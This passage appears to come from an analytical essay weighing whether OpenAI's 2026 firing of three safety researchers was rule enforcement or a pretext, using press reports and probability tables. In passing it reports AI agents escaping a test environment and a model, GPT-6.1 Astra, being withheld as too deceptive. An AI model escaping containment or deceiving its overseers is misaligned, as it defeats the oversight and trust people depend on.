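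Korbak and Balesni had written a letter together before they posted their accounts, so the accounts support each other less than those of two separate witnesses would. But outside reporting gives some support to what they say their exit conversations were about. Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* the allegation that the three had shared information with an external safety group. The report appeared on the day the news broke, a week before either of them publicly described his exit conversation.

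### How OpenAI's account developed

OpenAI added to its account of the firings without changing it much. If it had replaced one reason with another, readers would have had grounds to suspect that neither was the real one. On 1 October it alleged a "pattern of misconduct". On 9 October it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

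OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company had alleged a pattern from the start, so it didn't invent that claim after the letter appeared. But its account is vague, which makes it easy to keep consistent. "More than once" could mean that each of the three broke several rules or that they broke one each, and "beyond" the evaluator's work could refer to Wang's mailbox alone.

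The same word is also a concession, because if the misconduct went beyond dealings with the evaluator, those dealings were presumably part of it. This fits what Korbak and Balesni said they heard as they were leaving.

Like the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, OpenAI gave no examples. It may have had legal or security reasons for not publishing details, but these would mostly not have stopped it from writing to the three researchers directly. Balesni invited it to do so and predicted that it wouldn't.

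### Records made at the time

The memo of 7 October is the only internal document that OpenAI is known to have released about the case. It is evidence of what the company told its staff, including the sentence "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", but not of why managers had decided the week before to dismiss the researchers. Its author evidently knew the letter's recommendations a day before the public did, so OpenAI had time to prepare a response that would read well in the press.

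According to EconoTimes' summary of the Journal's 22 October investigation, security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, a co-author of the Hugging Face report. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

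Other outlets retold this investigation with different emphasis. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a republished copy, introduces the three as people who had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) puts the suspected leak first, but its headline gives the impression that the researchers were fired only for using Signal. Because these articles retell the same investigation, they count as one source for what the security staff found.

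Disappearing messages look suspicious, but many people who care about privacy use them by habit. Suppose 60% of researchers leaking secrets would turn the feature on, as would 30% of those talking innocently with an outside safety expert. With these invented figures, its use would double the odds of a leak, raising a 20% probability to 33%. More importantly, the feature deletes the record that could have cleared the researchers. Greenblatt could still describe what he received, though he has his own relationship with OpenAI to protect.

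The content of the messages matters more than the app. 新智元 reported on 2 October that the alleged leak included part of OpenAI's infrastructure architecture, meaning how its computer systems fit together. Free Press Journal reported suspected leaks of model designs. Both outlets may be describing the same material, but their descriptions would support different conclusions. Investigators studying how agents escaped from a test environment would need to know something about the infrastructure. It is harder to see why they would need the design of an unreleased model, which could also help a competitor.

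The dates of any messages to Greenblatt also matter. One sent in August, while Redwood was examining the break-in at OpenAI's invitation, could probably be defended as official business, but one sent in late September would need a different justification.

METR must know a good deal about what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment to NPR. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation and probably owes it confidentiality, so its silence shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

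### How both sides could be right

The researchers could have broken a rule and also have been fired for their safety work. A manager who resents an employee may do nothing until that employee breaks a rule, then apply the maximum penalty.

Let *p₀* be the probability that a company fires an employee who breaks a certain rule but has never annoyed anyone important, and *p₁* the probability that it fires one who breaks the same rule and has. If annoying managers never protects anybody, then among the annoying rule-breakers who lose their jobs, the share who would otherwise have kept them is

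*(p₁ − p₀) / p₁*

| Ordinary rule-breakers fired (*p₀*) | Annoying rule-breakers fired (*p₁*) | Share of the second group's firings that the friction caused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

Every person in this table broke the rule, so OpenAI can't rebut the charge of pretext with only the proof of a violation it says it has. The company would also need to show that it treats other employees who break the rule the same way. If half the engineers at OpenAI message outside friends about work on Signal and keep their jobs, the researchers have a strong complaint even if they broke the policy.

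It is also possible that nobody acted in bad faith. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators discuss sensitive material with outsiders far more often than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break a rule about sharing it. If the rule is vague or approval is slow, someone trying to do the job well may break it every week. In that case, OpenAI would have fired the three researchers for conduct that their safety work led to, without wanting to punish the work itself.

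### Was the rule normally enforced?

There is some precedent in OpenAI's 2024 firing of two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Woo and Palazzolo reported the firings in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. It was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner's account of sharing a document with outside researchers resembles Balesni's.

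So OpenAI had already fired people over sharing information outside the company, which suggests it didn't invent the offence for Korbak and Balesni. But Aschenbrenner was on a safety team and Izmailov had spent time on one, so all five had a connection to safety. If safety staff made up 5% of the company, and OpenAI had picked a team at random for each of the two rounds of firings, the chance of picking safety both times would be 1 in 400.

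That comparison is unfair to OpenAI, though. If safety staff were half of the employees who regularly exchanged material with outside researchers, the chance would be 1 in 4. Reporters are also much more likely to write about a fired safety researcher than a fired salesman. OpenAI may have dismissed a dozen other people for mishandling files without anyone outside hearing of it, which could be checked in its personnel records.

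Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She may have been thinking of cases like that of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotic content. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired Beiermeister in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company and the employee disagree about the facts in that case too, so the two cases together don't show that either was a pretext.

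### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should also be true |
|---|---|
| Ordinary enforcement | Staff outside safety lost their jobs for similar acts, and the file contains warnings or findings about each person |
| Pretext | Managers complained about the three before anyone opened an investigation, and OpenAI cut back its work with METR afterwards |
| A security scare | OpenAI became stricter with everyone at about the same time, including people who had nothing to do with safety |

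Neither side gave the security scare enough attention. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. The Information had also just published details of an unreleased model. A company that believes it faces spies and leakers may treat anyone's careless sharing as a betrayal.

Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". That same week, 新智元 reports, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was too deceptive, a day before its annual developer conference. That decision put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, which counts against Balesni's explanation. But a company can be careful with its models and still resent employees who discuss them with outsiders.

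Wang's role in the debate about slowing AI development is also a poor explanation for her dismissal. According to the three researchers' letter, she coined the word "pacing" for it, but OpenAI had endorsed the open letter that used the word in July.

The prediction about how OpenAI would treat outside evaluators is the easiest for outsiders to test. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluation, and EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks. Signed contracts would be only modest evidence against the pretext explanation, because by then OpenAI had a public accusation to disprove. The terms of the contracts would reveal more than their number, because an assessor who can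 read internal messages and talk to staff without a manager present can examine much more than one who only receives a finished model to test.

### Fear among colleagues

OpenAI's statements about its motives can't settle whether colleagues became afraid, because even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know what the offence was. Wang thought colleagues would draw this lesson: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

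The three had already left, so they knew about the mood inside OpenAI only from friends. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the letter is addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. Those bodies could ask the staff directly. Forlini describes continuing controversy within the company, which suggests that employees hadn't stopped talking to one another, though they may have stopped talking to outsiders. Anyone at OpenAI with contacts at METR or Redwood would have noticed that security had asked to look through colleagues' personal phones.

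OpenAI may have wanted some of this caution. If employees moved their conversations from Signal to an approved system, the company lost nothing it would openly say it valued. But if they stopped telling evaluators about problems, the outside scrutiny OpenAI promised is weaker, even if every contract goes ahead.

### A judgement on each question

EconoTimes' account of 23 October mentions no lawsuit or official inquiry over the dismissals. A lawsuit could have followed later, and it would force OpenAI to produce its investigation file. The probabilities below are judgements based on the evidence up to that date.

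| Question | Probability of yes | Record that would change it most |
|---|---|---|
| Did at least one of the three break a written rule? | 85% | The policy itself, and any approval covering what they did |
| Did all three? | 55% | Separate findings for each person, including the mailbox log and Wang's request to IT |
| Would OpenAI have fired other staff for the same acts? | 50% | Its penalties for similar violations since 2024 |
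| Was contact with outside safety groups part of the reason? | 90% | An investigation file that rests on other conduct |
| Did managers use the violations as a pretext to punish safety concerns? | 30% | Their messages about the three from before the investigation |
| Did one of the three tell The Information about Astra? | 20% | Evidence of contact with its reporters before 1 September |
| Did some colleagues become more afraid to speak to outsiders? | 90% | An anonymous survey of safety staff by someone OpenAI doesn't control |
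| Did METR keep the access it had before? | 60% | A signed agreement that sets out what METR may see |

The 85% figure is based on OpenAI's repeated and fairly specific claim, the Signal chats, and the fact that none of the three replies rules out a breach of procedure. The figure for all three is much lower because the company never published separate charges and because Wang's case has little in common with the other two.

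The 30% estimate for pretext is the most debatable. There is an even chance that OpenAI would have treated other employees more leniently, but the reason could be alarm about leaks rather than hostility to safety concerns. That alarm would have most affected people whose jobs involved talking to outsiders. Someone who thinks OpenAI's managers have a long record of punishing dissent could reasonably say 50%. A single message in which a manager complained about the researchers' criticism before anyone suspected them of a violation would justify an even higher estimate.
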